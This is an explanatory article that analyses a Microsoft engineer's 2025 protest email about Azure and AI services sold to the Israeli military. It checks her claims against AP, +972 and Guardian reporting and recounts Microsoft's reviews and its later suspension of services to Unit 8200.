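# Ibtihal Aboussad's email to Microsoft employees on AI and Israeli military contracts

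## The email and the protest that preceded it

On 4 April 2025 Ibtihal Aboussad, a software engineer at Microsoft, interrupted the company's 50th anniversary event in Redmond, Washington, to protest against its business with the Israeli military. Shortly afterwards she emailed colleagues across the company to explain the protest. She argued that Microsoft's cloud and AI services were helping Israel to surveil and kill Palestinians, and asked readers to sign a petition against the contracts. Microsoft fired her three days later.

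The war Aboussad was protesting began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Islamist group that governed Gaza, attacked Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking about 250 hostages. By the day of Microsoft's anniversary event, Israel's assault on Gaza had killed over 50,000 Palestinians, according to Gazan health officials, and displaced nearly all of the territory's 2.3 million people, Singh and Dastin reported in *Microsoft AI CEO's remarks interrupted by pro-Palestinian protester* (2025).

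Azure, the product at issue, is Microsoft's cloud platform. Microsoft rents out storage, computing power and AI services through it, and customers use these to build their own systems. The AI services include translation, speech-to-text and the language models of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Israel's Ministry of Defense is a customer and signs the Israeli military's contracts with Microsoft. The military's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, intercepts and analyses communications. Aboussad does not name the unit in her email, but it became central to later reporting on Azure.

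Aboussad was an organiser with No Azure for Apartheid, a campaign of current and former Microsoft employees. Its founders, Hossam Nasr and Abdo Mohamed, describe its origins in The New Arab's *Ex-Microsoft employees expose company's role in Gaza genocide* (2025). They formally launched it in May 2024 with four demands: that Microsoft stop selling Azure to the Israeli military and government, disclose all its ties to them, call for a permanent ceasefire, and protect employees who speak up for Palestinians.

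### The interruption

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, was on stage at a livestreamed event, presenting new features of Copilot, the company's AI assistant, when Aboussad walked towards him. "Fifty-thousand people have died and Microsoft powers this genocide in our region," she shouted, according to O'Brien's Associated Press article *Microsoft workers say they've been fired after 50th anniversary protest* (2025). Suleyman broke off and thanked her for her protest. She then told him that he and all of Microsoft had blood on their hands, and threw a keffiyeh, a scarf that has become a symbol of support for Palestinians, onto the stage before security led her out.

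Later that day a second engineer, Vaniya Agrawal, interrupted a discussion between Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and his predecessors Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer. In Democracy Now!'s *Microsoft Worker Fired for Israel Protest*, Agrawal called what she and Aboussad did "a very coordinated and planned protest" and credited others in the campaign who had worked behind the scenes.

In the email, Aboussad describes herself as a software engineer who has spent three and a half years in AI Platform, one of Microsoft's engineering organisations. She also writes of having "moved to" AI Platform, so she presumably spent some of those years elsewhere in the company. She worked on the speech recognition engine, according to NBC Miami's *Microsoft birthday celebration interrupted by employees protesting use of AI*, a story by CNBC journalists who had seen the email. Turning speech into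 text was therefore her own line of work, and her complaint about Microsoft rests partly on press reports that the Israeli military used Azure to transcribe intercepted phone calls.

### How the email travelled, and its four parts

Much of the email must have been written before the protest it describes. Aboussad and Agrawal wrote their two messages with the campaign beforehand, according to the campaign's note to Agrawal (2025), in *Why I'm Leaving Microsoft*. That would explain how Aboussad could send a long text with quotations and links so soon after security had removed her, when she lost access to her work accounts at about the same time. It may also explain why the email is signed "A concerned Microsoft employee" even though Aboussad gives her first name near the top. The signature looks like a leftover from joint drafting.

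The Daily Star's *Read the email of the fired Microsoft employee* says the email went to hundreds of employees. Neowin's *"Microsoft using AI for war and genocide" cried protesting staff* reports that Microsoft told The Verge, the technology news site that broke the story, that Aboussad had used distribution lists containing thousands. The larger figure is the better one, since the company had no reason to inflate it. The recipients included Suleyman, Nadella, the finance chief Amy Hood and the company's president, Brad Smith. The campaign says that the two emails drew hundreds of positive reactions before Microsoft blocked replies, forwards and further reactions. These restrictions did not contain the message, since The Verge published the full text and The Daily Star and Neowin reprinted it.

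The email opens with Aboussad's reasons for protesting. She had learned that her organisation's work was, as she saw it, powering a genocide, and colleagues who objected had achieved nothing. The next section, "We are witnessing a genocide", describes the war. In the longest section, "We are Complicit", she sets out Microsoft's involvement, including a $133 million contract with the Ministry of Defense that the Associated Press had reported, and argues that every employee shares responsibility for it. In "Call to Action", she asks colleagues to sign the petition, press the company's leaders and talk to one another. She also reminds them that Microsoft has given way to similar pressure before, over apartheid South Africa and over AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition startup.

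### Silenced colleagues and the vigil

Aboussad presents the interruption as a last resort. She writes that for a year and a half, Microsoft's Arab, Palestinian and Muslim employees had been "silenced, intimidated, harassed, and doxxed, with impunity from Microsoft". (Doxxing means publishing people's personal details so that others can target them.) Her one concrete example is "the firing of two employees for simply holding a vigil".

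On 24 October 2024, Nasr and Mohamed held a lunchtime vigil at the Redmond campus for Palestinians killed in Gaza, and Microsoft dismissed them by phone that evening, as O'Brien reported in *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* (2024). The company had not authorised the vigil, but the two men said it resembled the charity campaigns for people in need that Microsoft lets its staff run. Microsoft said only that it had "ended the employment of some individuals in accordance with internal policy". It cited privacy and did not say whether the vigil was the reason.

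"Simply" is the least accurate word in Aboussad's sentence. Nasr told O'Brien that the vigil was meant both to honour the dead and to draw attention to what he called Microsoft's complicity. He later told The New Arab that he had spent the previous year criticising Microsoft inside and outside the company, and that it had already withheld his bonus and pay rise, barred him from internal social media and sent him on thirteen training courses in two weeks. He believed the company "was trying to get rid of me". If he is right, the vigil was more the occasion for his firing than the cause. That makes Aboussad's sentence less exact but hardly helps Microsoft, because it would mean the company was punishing a critic well before he organised the vigil.

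Some evidence supports the doxxing charge too. Months earlier, the watchdog group Stop Antisemitism had urged Nadella to act against Nasr for his public stances on Israel. According to Nasr, the group announced his dismissal on social media more than an hour before Microsoft called to tell him. It did not answer O'Brien's question about how it knew. Someone had evidently told the group, but whether that was Microsoft's management, a hostile colleague or someone else is unknown. The episode is therefore stronger evidence for Aboussad's claim that outsiders were targeting employees than for her claim that Microsoft let them do so.

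The evidence for the claim "silenced" is mostly the campaigners' testimony, though some of it is specific. Mohamed says that on the day No Azure for Apartheid launched its internal petition, someone filed a fault report against it in the most severe category, which Microsoft reserves for outages across several regions. Staff then took down the short links to the petition, and later the campaign's internal website. Nasr says that when the campaign pointed to a rule requiring the company to consult a link's owner before removing it, Microsoft replied that it had just changed the rule. Mohamed also says that managers ignored the campaign's questions at question-and-answer sessions, even when employees had voted them to the top of the list.

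Microsoft's statement on the day of the protest did not address these particulars. It said that the company provides "many avenues for all voices to be heard" and asks only that people avoid disrupting the business. The best-documented case before April 2025 shows that this allowance was narrow. In February, five employees stood in a line at a meeting with Nadella, wearing shirts that together spelled out "Does our code kill kids?" Agrawal describes the protest as silent, but according to Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employee Disrupts 50th Anniversary Over Israel AI Contracts*, the company had the employees removed.

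### Over 300,000 dead

Aboussad writes that the war had "so far killed by some estimates over 300,000 Gazans". She gives no source for the figure, which is six times the one she had just shouted at Suleyman.

The number she gave on stage was the health ministry's count. Judging by its size, the number in the email probably comes from Devi Sridhar, a professor of public health at the University of Edinburgh, who projected in The Guardian that the toll could be as high as 335,000. In a later article on the death toll, The New Arab mentions the projection and concedes that it may be too high because it extrapolates from other wars.

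The best-known extrapolation of this type is a letter to the medical journal The Lancet, *Counting the dead in Gaza* (2024). Wars also kill indirectly, through disease, hunger and the collapse of hospitals, and in recent conflicts there have been three to fifteen times as many indirect deaths as direct ones. As a conservative estimate, the letter assumes four indirect deaths for each of the 37,396 deaths reported in Gaza by then. Adding the direct and indirect deaths gives a total of about 187,000, which the letter reports as "up to 186 000".

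Aboussad's sentence does not match the letter's estimate. She writes "so far", but the letter's total includes people who would die in the months and years to come even if the fighting stopped at once. She also writes "killed", which suggests bombs and bullets, but four fifths of the letter's total would be indirect deaths. Applying the same ratio to the April 2025 count of 50,000 gives 250,000, which is still below her figure.

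Better evidence came ten months after the email, when Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) published *Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, a survey of 2,000 households in Gaza conducted between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Interviewers asked each household who its members were just before the war and what had happened to each of them. This made it the first survey of deaths in Gaza that did not rely on the ministry's records. The researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths, compared with the 49,000 health officials were reporting at the time, and 16,300 non-violent deaths, according to Ayyub (2026), in *Gaza deaths in war's first 15 months higher than reported, study says*. Women, children and the elderly made up about 56% of those who died violently.

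Many of the 16,300 would have died in peacetime too. The researchers estimated 8,540 excess non-violent deaths, above the number expected in a normal period, with a range of 4,540 to 12,500, according to figures reproduced by Gript. That is about one excess non-violent death for every nine violent ones, far below a ratio of four to one.

The survey's total was about 91,500 deaths from all causes by early January 2025. Deaths in the three months between then and the email, which included a two-month ceasefire, cannot come close to making up the difference between that total and Aboussad's figure. Her figure was about three times too high, though she could not have known the survey's results. The official count she used on stage was about a third too low.

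Israel has long questioned the ministry's tallies because Hamas controls it. In January 2026 a senior Israeli officer told Israeli media that the tallies were broadly accurate, but the army then said that this did not reflect its official data. *Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* reviews the literature and reports that recent studies show no systematic over-reporting.

### The fifteen rescue workers

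Aboussad writes that it was revealed "just days ago" that Israel had killed fifteen paramedics and rescue workers, "executing them 'one by one'" before burying them in the sand. The core of this is accurate. UN Geneva's *Gaza aid worker killings* (2025) recounts that Israeli forces killed the fifteen in southern Gaza on 23 March 2025, and that a UN-led team dug their bodies out of a shallow grave a week later.

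The word "executing" is less well supported. The words in quotation marks match those of Jonathan Whittall, the head of the UN humanitarian office in Gaza, but he was talking about vehicles: "The ambulances were hit one by one," in Arab News' *Gaza mass grave underscores ‘war without limits’, UN official says* (2025). The UN's written statement, quoted in OPB's *Israeli troops killed 15 Palestinian medics and buried them* (2025), says that Israeli forces killed a first team and that further teams sent to rescue it were "struck one after another over several hours". This describes repeated fire on marked rescue crews, which is grave, but not soldiers shooting captives in turn.

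The Israeli military said at first that its troops had fired on vehicles approaching without coordination, headlights or emergency signals, and that several militants were among the dead, according to Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Bodies of 15 rescue workers recovered from grave in Gaza* (2025). Within the week, a video from the phone of one of the dead medics showed the ambulances with their lights on, and the military changed its account. After an inquiry later in April, the military admitted "professional failures" and rejected the allegation of executions.

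### What the courts and the UN had concluded

Aboussad's most consequential statement about the war is that the United Nations and the International Court of Justice (ICJ) "have concluded that this is a genocide". This was wrong about the court and premature about the UN.

The ICJ settles disputes between states, and South Africa had brought a case against Israel under the Genocide Convention in December 2023. In January 2024 the court ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocidal acts in Gaza. The order was provisional, and to grant it the judges needed to find only that the rights South Africa invoked were plausible and at urgent risk. Joan Donoghue, the court's president at the time, later explained on the BBC that the court had not decided that the claim of genocide was plausible. The case was still undecided when Aboussad sent her email, and ten days later the court gave Israel until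 January 2026 to file its written defence.

Her claim is better supported when she lists apartheid among the abuses that the court had condemned. In a July 2024 advisory opinion, the ICJ found that Israel had breached the treaty article that prohibits racial segregation and apartheid. It did not say which of the two it meant, and the finding concerned the West Bank and East Jerusalem.

She is also right that the International Criminal Court, a separate body that tries individuals, had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The November 2024 warrants named the prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant, and alleged murder, persecution and the use of starvation as a method of warfare. They did not include a charge of genocide, which readers could easily miss because she mentions genocide and the warrants in the same sentence.

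By April 2025, several people and panels working under the UN's name had come close to her claim. Francesca Albanese, the UN special rapporteur on the Palestinian territories, reported in March 2024 that there were reasonable grounds to believe Israel was committing genocide. In March 2025, a commission of inquiry set up by the UN Human Rights Council accused Israel of "genocidal acts" in its destruction of reproductive health care, but did not make a general finding of genocide. In September 2025, five months after the email, the same commission concluded that Israel had committed genocide in Gaza. Neither the commission nor the rapporteurs, who are independent experts, speak for the UN as a whole. Israel denies committing genocide and called the September report distorted and false.

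## The email's claims about Microsoft and their press sources

Aboussad gave hardly any sources for her claims about the war, but she relied on press reports for her claims about Microsoft's part in it. Three passages in "We are Complicit" come almost word for word from an investigation that the Associated Press (AP) published on 18 February 2025. She also used, without naming it, reporting from a month earlier about leaked documents.

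### The two investigations

AP's reporters interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, three of them reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Most spoke anonymously. The reporters also reviewed internal company data and documents, including one with the terms of the $133 million contract. The company data are good evidence of how heavily the military used Microsoft's services. AP's account of what soldiers did with those services depends on the interviews. The most important part of that account, how a phone call leads to a target, depends mainly on one officer.

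The January 2025 documents are commercial records from Israel's Ministry of Defense and files from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Drop Site News, an American outlet, obtained documents and shared them with The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. In interviews, seven people in the ministry, the army and the arms industry told the reporters that the army had come to depend on civilian cloud companies for its operations in Gaza, according to +972 Magazine's *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*. The purchase records mostly show who bought what, and +972 acknowledges that it could not tell from them how the various units used the tools.

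Both investigations found that use rose steeply after 7 October 2023 and that Unit 8200 was among the customers. Some of AP's internal data may overlap with the January documents, though, so the findings may not be fully independent.

### The $133 million contract

Aboussad writes that "there is" a $133 million contract between Microsoft and the Ministry of Defense. AP describes it in the past tense, as a three-year contract that began in 2021 and made Israel Microsoft's second-largest military customer after the United States. By those dates, the contract expired in 2024, at least three months before the email.

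Judging by later reporting, Aboussad was probably right that Microsoft had a large contract with the ministry, but the one she cited had expired. In *Revealed*, a Middle East Eye report based on documents, Shehadi (2026) found that Microsoft had signed a $125 million contract with Israel in 2024. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the ministry was due to renew its contract with Microsoft at the end of that year. If both articles refer to the same agreement, it followed the 2021 contract and was in force when Aboussad wrote.

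The $133 million contract was worth about $44 million a year over three years. Microsoft's revenue at the time was around $200 billion a year, so the contract brought in roughly one dollar in every 4,500. Losing it would have had little effect on the company's finances, which fits the campaign's argument that Microsoft could afford to walk away. It also means very little of any employee's salary came from it.

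The $133 million figure is an unreliable guide to the size of the whole relationship. Grim and Ahmed (2025) explain in Drop Site's own article, *The Israeli military is one of Microsoft's top AI customers*, that the ministry is an umbrella customer, under which units sign contracts from their own budgets. They could not establish the total. They also report that Microsoft gave the military major discounts, in which case the price understates the quantity of services. But some of the $133 million may have paid for ordinary office software, since AP does not break the contract down and, according to Globes, the ministry's agreements with Microsoft also include Windows and Office licences.

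Aboussad adds that Microsoft's software, cloud and consulting work for the Israeli military and government had totalled "millions in profit". The press reports give sales rather than profits, so they would support "millions in revenue" instead. The clearest figure is the $10 million that the ministry spent on 19,000 hours of engineering support between October 2023 and June 2024, or about $530 an hour.

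### How fast the military's use grew

According to Aboussad's longest quotation from AP, the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI's AI rose to nearly 200 times its level before the attack, and the data it stored on Microsoft's servers doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). She copied the figures correctly, but she also copied AP's date for the peak in AI use, "last March", which meant March 2024 when AP published it in February 2025. Colleagues who read her email on 4 April 2025 would naturally have taken it to mean the month just past, when Israel had resumed the war, and concluded that the military's use of Microsoft's AI was peaking as they read.

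The January 2025 documents yielded several more growth figures, with different starting points.

| What grew | Compared with | Measured in | Change | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Use of Microsoft and OpenAI AI | About the week before the attack | March 2024 | Nearly 200 times | AP |
| Use of Azure AI services | September 2023 | October 2023 | 7 times | +972 Magazine |
| Use of Azure AI services | September 2023 | March 2024 | 64 times | +972 Magazine |
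| Data stored | About the week before the attack | July 2024 | Doubled | AP |
| Cloud storage use | June 2023 | April 2024 | Up more than 155% | Grim and Ahmed |
| Average cloud storage use | Four months before the war | First six months of the war | Up 60% | +972 Magazine |

AP's multiple for March 2024 is about three times +972's, and different baselines probably explain much of the gap. AP's wording is awkward ("before the week leading up to" the attack), but its baseline seems to be a single week, while +972's is the whole of September. That week was the Jewish holiday of Sukkot, when many Israelis are off work, so use may have been unusually low. AP also writes that use "spiked", which could mean it picked the busiest days or week of March, whereas +972 compared monthly totals. AP doesn't explain what it counted, which might have been money, requests or the amount of text processed.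 +972's 64-fold figure is safer to quote because its baseline is clearer.

Either multiple is hard to interpret without the starting amount, which neither AP nor +972 gives. A 64-fold rise from $1,000 in September 2023 would bring the army's monthly bill for AI services to $64,000, a trivial sum for a military at war, while the same rise from $100,000 would bring it to $6.4 million. The starting amount may have been low, because the army had begun buying GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, only in August 2023, and GPT-4 later accounted for about a quarter of the army's use of Azure AI services.

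General enthusiasm for language models cannot explain the whole rise, however. The sevenfold jump came in October 2023, the month the war began, which suggests that the war contributed. Translation, an older technology, also made up about half of average monthly use during the war's first year.

The storage figure is less dramatic but more informative, because it includes an amount. If the data doubled to 13.6 petabytes, the military already had nearly 7 petabytes on Microsoft's servers before the attack. By AP's comparison, a digital copy of all the books in the Library of Congress would take up about one 350th of the later total, but AP does not report what the data were. The military used Azure for email and file management as well as for combat and intelligence, according to Ynet's *Not just Google*, a summary of The Guardian's findings.

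### From an intercepted call to a target

The third passage Aboussad took from AP matters most to her case because it connects Azure to the choice of targets. The account comes from an Israeli intelligence officer who works with the systems.

The military intercepts phone calls, texts and audio messages through mass surveillance. It compiles them on Azure, then transcribes and translates them so that analysts can search hours of Arabic speech as text. The officer said he used Azure to find, for example, a conversation between two people within a 50-page document, or passages in which people gave each other directions. Analysts can then check what they find against the military's own AI systems to work out a location.

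Microsoft did not build those in-house systems, according to AP. Gospel suggests targets for strikes, and Lavender scores people from 0 to 100 on how likely they are to be militants, based partly on intercepted calls. Officers then decide whether to strike. The military told AP that an Arabic-speaking officer must review any translated call used to identify a target.

According to this account, Azure stores the intelligence and makes it searchable, while the military's own software proposes targets and people approve them. Aboussad includes the words "in-house targeting systems" in her quotation, but she blurs this distinction in her own sentences, for example when she writes that "our 'responsible' AI work powers this surveillance and murder".

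Although Azure is used early in the process, it can still contribute to harm because a mistake in a transcript or translation can affect later steps. The officer gave AP an example. Arabic uses the same word for "payment" and for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube. A machine translation into Hebrew chose the wrong meaning, and the person checking it did not notice at first. People who had only talked about payments could have ended up on target lists, but the officer happened to be there and caught the error. AP does not identify the translation software, so it may not have been Microsoft's.

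Other evidence supports the first half of the officer's account. The company data AP reviewed showed heavy use of transcription and translation tools after 7 October. Two sources in Unit 8200 told +972 Magazine that the Military Intelligence Directorate had bought storage and AI services from Azure to gather intelligence. Four months after the email, the magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' calls on Azure. The email's best-supported claim is that the military used Azure for surveillance.

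There is less evidence that Microsoft's technology contributed to particular strikes. AP reconstructed in detail one mistaken strike on a car in southern Lebanon in November 2023, which killed three young sisters and their grandmother. An intelligence officer thought that AI had probably pinpointed a house and that people had then decided to hit the car. AP did not connect Azure to the strike, and its sources said it was extremely hard to tell when AI had contributed to an error, because analysts combine it with so much other intelligence. Microsoft later said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

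Aboussad writes that the purpose of selling her work to Israel was "spying on and murdering" civilians, including journalists, doctors, aid workers and whole families. AP's reporting supports the claim about spying. It also gives reason to fear that the AI tools contribute to civilian deaths, but it offers no evidence that anyone bought or sold them in order to murder civilians.

### Aboussad's own work

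Aboussad writes that she would not have joined AI Platform if she had known that her "work on transcription scenarios" would help to transcribe phone calls and "better target Palestinians".

The ministry bought transcription from Microsoft. +972 lists a speech-to-text tool among the ministry's purchases, and Grim and Ahmed report that speech and voice services made up roughly a quarter of the military's use, after translation and OpenAI's models. The officer's account links transcription on Azure to intercepted calls. The link between the tool the military used and the speech recognition engine that Aboussad worked on still has to be established.

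That link is plausible, because a cloud company usually sells the same underlying engine to many customers, so an improvement made for one reaches the others. But neither AP nor +972 names the speech model the military used. Some of the transcription may have run on Whisper, an OpenAI model that can handle Arabic, rather than on anything built in Aboussad's organisation. She may have known more than the reporters about where her code was used, but she does not claim so in the email and cites a press source for the point.

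She also complains that nobody told her Microsoft "would sell" her work to the Israeli military. By her own account, she had been a software engineer there since about October 2021, the year the $133 million contract began. The military was already a major customer, or about to become one, when she arrived. She may still have known nothing about it. AP points out that Microsoft's 40-page report on responsible AI for 2024 does not mention its military contracts.

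### The target bank and the population registry

After quoting AP, Aboussad makes the stronger claim, in her own words, that "Microsoft AI" powers the military's most "sensitive and highly classified projects", including its "target bank" and the Palestinian population registry. She names no source for this claim.

The quoted words about classified projects probably come from The Guardian's article on the January 2025 documents. Ynet's summary of that article has nearly the same phrase, in a sentence about Microsoft working closely with the military's intelligence branch, including Unit 8200. That sentence does not mention AI. Describing such collaboration, one officer told +972 that Azure staff came to an army base before the war to discuss building a system on Microsoft's cloud for monitoring Palestinians. They became so embedded that he thought of them as people "already working with the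 unit".

Aboussad added the word "most," although it has some basis. +972 reports that, according to the documents, Microsoft handles "sensitive workloads" for the ministry that no other cloud company does.

Aboussad lists the target bank under intelligence projects, but it belongs to Ofek, an air force unit, and has no obvious connection with those projects. +972 names Ofek among the units that used Azure services but does not specify which services. According to DCD, a trade publication about data centres, The Guardian reported that the unit used Microsoft's communications and messaging systems. Email and chat are useful to the people who manage the target database, but they are neither the database itself nor AI.

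The claim grew as others repeated it. Arab News' *Microsoft's ties to IDF deepened during Gaza war, investigation reveals* (2025) reports that Ofek used Microsoft services to "develop" its target banks. Ten weeks later, Aboussad's email said that Microsoft AI was powering them. Ofek may have used Microsoft services for more than messaging. About a third of the purchases in the documents were for systems with no internet connection, which +972 takes as a sign of combat or intelligence use. But that proportion covers purchases across the military and does not show that the target bank used Microsoft's AI.

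Aboussad's claim about the population registry is better supported. The army uses a system called Rolling Stone to manage the registry and the movement of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza, and +972 reports from the documents that Azure maintains this system. Her claim would have matched its source if she had written "Microsoft's cloud" instead of referring to AI.

### "More lethal and destructive"

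Aboussad concludes that Microsoft's cloud and AI made the Israeli military "more lethal and destructive in Gaza than they otherwise could" have been. The best evidence for this comes from Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the military's central computing unit. Dembinsky told a conference in July 2024 that the ground invasion had overwhelmed the army's own systems. The army therefore turned to civilian companies for computing power and AI tools, and Dembinsky credited cloud providers with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza.

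AP also saw a support request from about two weeks after the Hamas attack. In it, someone at Unit 8200's base asked Microsoft to postpone planned maintenance for the rest of the year because any downtime could affect "life-saving systems". The military evidently had systems on Azure that it needed to keep running in wartime.

In an air campaign, effectiveness is close to lethality, though not identical to it. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli reserves, told AP that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike, and that with AI systems the military was approving hundreds a week. The military also says that AI produces targets faster, but denies any loss of accuracy.

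It is unclear how much of this was Microsoft's doing. Mimran was talking about AI systems in general, and the military built Gospel and Lavender itself. When Dembinsky praised the cloud providers, the screen behind her showed the logos of Google and Amazon as well as Azure's. Those two companies had beaten Microsoft to Project Nimbus, the Israeli government's $1.2 billion cloud contract, and could presumably have taken on at least some of Microsoft's military work. By May 2026, according to estimates cited by Globes, the military's computing units had already moved much of their cloud infrastructure to the two companies.

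## What Microsoft and the Israeli military answered, and what the company's reviews found

### The military's case for AI

The Israeli military defended its use of AI to AP, saying that the tools make intelligence work more accurate and have often helped limit civilian casualties. It said analysts use them to help identify targets, then independently examine the targets with senior officers, who weigh the military advantage against the harm to civilians. An Arabic-speaking officer also reviews translated calls.

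If this is right, AI can protect civilians, because an analyst who can search more of the intelligence is less likely to pick the wrong house. But the defence depends on how well officers check each target, and the pace of approvals that Mimran described probably leaves them much less time to do so.

### "No evidence to date"

On 15 May 2025, six weeks after Aboussad's email, Microsoft (2025) answered at length in an unsigned blog post. It described its dealings with the Ministry of Defense as a "standard commercial relationship" under the same terms of service as any other customer's. Microsoft said that internal reviewers and an outside firm, which it did not name, had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. They had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza, and no evidence that the ministry had broken the terms.

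Microsoft also said that militaries typically run surveillance and operations on their own software or on products from defence suppliers, and that it had provided nothing of that type. It acknowledged going beyond its ordinary contracts in the weeks after 7 October, when it gave the Israeli government limited emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

AP reported that the military had its own targeting systems and used Azure to prepare the intelligence, so the point about software is a response to a claim AP had not made.

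In the post, Microsoft conceded that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or what the ministry does on other companies' clouds. Its reviews covered neither. This is a big gap, because Microsoft presumably could not see the offline systems mentioned in the January 2025 documents.

No Azure for Apartheid called the statement "filled with both lies and contradictions", according to eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?* Nasr complained that Microsoft denied causing harm "in one breath" while admitting that it did not know how customers used its technology. Strictly speaking, Microsoft did not contradict itself, since it claimed only to have found no evidence of harm. But its search could not cover the ministry's own servers, so it provides little evidence about what happened there.

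Microsoft declined to explain how its AI models had helped the Israeli military translate and sort intelligence for airstrikes, Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) reported for AP in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*. It also did not say whether it or the outside firm had consulted the military. Nasr called the statement a "PR stunt", and the campaign asked Microsoft to publish the firm's full report.

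Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told AP it was new for a company to dictate terms of use to a government at war, as Microsoft had in the statement. She compared it to a tank manufacturer telling a country what it could use its tanks for. Microsoft enforced its terms four months later.

### "A million calls an hour"

On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had been using Azure since 2022 to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Their reporters had spoken to 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and The Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents.

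Israel has long intercepted Palestinian calls. But Unit 8200's own servers had room only for the calls of tens of thousands of people it already suspected, according to +972 Magazine. With Azure, it could record calls first and choose among them later. Sources in The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*, whose title was a mantra within the unit, said that it typically kept calls for about a month and that officers who became interested in someone could play back that person's earlier conversations.

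According to the documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. How much of it belonged to Unit 8200 is not publicly known, but the total was large enough to include the archive that the sources described. A million calls an hour for 30 days makes 720 million calls. If they lasted three minutes on average, they would come to 36 million hours, less than a fifth of the total.

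Three Unit 8200 sources said that the archive had helped officers prepare airstrikes. Sources in the unit also said that officers had used intelligence from the calls to research and identify bombing targets. One of the three said that before a strike on a person in a crowded area, officers would examine the calls of people nearby. The Guardian does not report what they were looking for. They may have been checking, as a precaution, that the target was there or who else was.

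One officer said that when the army lacked a good reason to arrest someone in the West Bank, it would "find the excuse" in the archive. But several of the sources defended the system, saying it had prevented deadly attacks on Israelis.

A senior Microsoft source told The Guardian that the company had instructed Israeli defence officials not to use its systems to identify targets for lethal strikes. If so, Microsoft had considered such use a real possibility.

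How much the company knew about the calls is disputed. Microsoft said its work with Unit 8200 concerned cybersecurity and it had never been aware of any surveillance of civilians. Nadella met the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, in November 2021, but Microsoft said Nadella attended for only ten minutes and did not discuss what the data contained. According to the company's own record of the meeting, however, he suggested starting with certain workloads and moving gradually towards 70% of the unit's data.

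That does not show Nadella knew about the phone calls, since Sariel seems to have mentioned only "sensitive workloads". The evidence is stronger for Microsoft's engineers, who the documents suggest understood the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. One source said of the Israeli staff, "You don't have to be a genius to figure it out."

The Israeli military first replied that it works with companies under legally supervised agreements and follows international law. After publication, it said that Microsoft was not working with it, and never had been, "on the storage or processing of data". This is hard to believe, since Microsoft had said in May that it sold the ministry cloud and AI services. Perhaps the military meant that it bought storage from Microsoft but did not work with the company on it.

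### The Covington review and the cut-off

On 15 August Microsoft announced a second inquiry, led by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consultancy. The company acknowledged that The Guardian had made "additional and precise allegations", and said that its terms of service prohibited using Azure to store calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians.

Six weeks later, on 25 September, Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting "elements of The Guardian's reporting". This included evidence that the ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands, as well as AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit within the ministry was using.

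Smith did not name the unit or say it had broken the rules. But Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated the terms of service by storing the surveillance data on Azure, according to Davies and Abraham (2025) in *Israel/OPT*.

The investigators read only Microsoft's business records, such as financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft does not look at customers' content in this type of investigation. These records can show how much storage a customer used and where, which services it paid for, and what Microsoft's staff wrote to one another about it. But they can't show whose voices are on a recording or what an officer did after listening to it.

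Hospitals and newspapers that use Azure have as much reason as armies to want this privacy, but it also makes it hard for Microsoft to enforce its own ban on mass surveillance without outside help. Smith came close to admitting this when he thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments.

As far as anyone knows, the cut-off ended Microsoft's part in the archive, but it probably did not end the archive itself. Microsoft later cited press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. In December 2025 the campaign group Eko filed a complaint with Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Microsoft in the EU. Citing allegations from Microsoft employees, Eko accused the company of helping to remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres, according to Bloomberg's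 *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025). Al-Monitor (2025) reported that the regulator confirmed it was assessing the complaint. Customers are normally free to move their own data, so the strength of the complaint depends largely on what Microsoft knew at the time.

Rights groups welcomed the cut-off but wanted Microsoft to do more. In *Israel/Palestine* (2025), Human Rights Watch called it "an important first step" and published a joint letter asking the company to re-examine all its contracts with the Israeli authorities.

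### The departures at Microsoft Israel

The first review may have found nothing because the people who knew the most did not share what they knew. Within days of its first article, The Guardian reported concern that staff in Israel had concealed details of the work from their superiors, according to Arab News.

In May 2026 Globes reported that Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft's Israeli sales and marketing office, was leaving after four years, and that several managers in its governance department had already left. Microsoft's headquarters had sent investigators to Israel several weeks earlier. They questioned Haimovich over a claim that the local management had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. Microsoft moved the office, which had reported to Dubai, under its French subsidiary.

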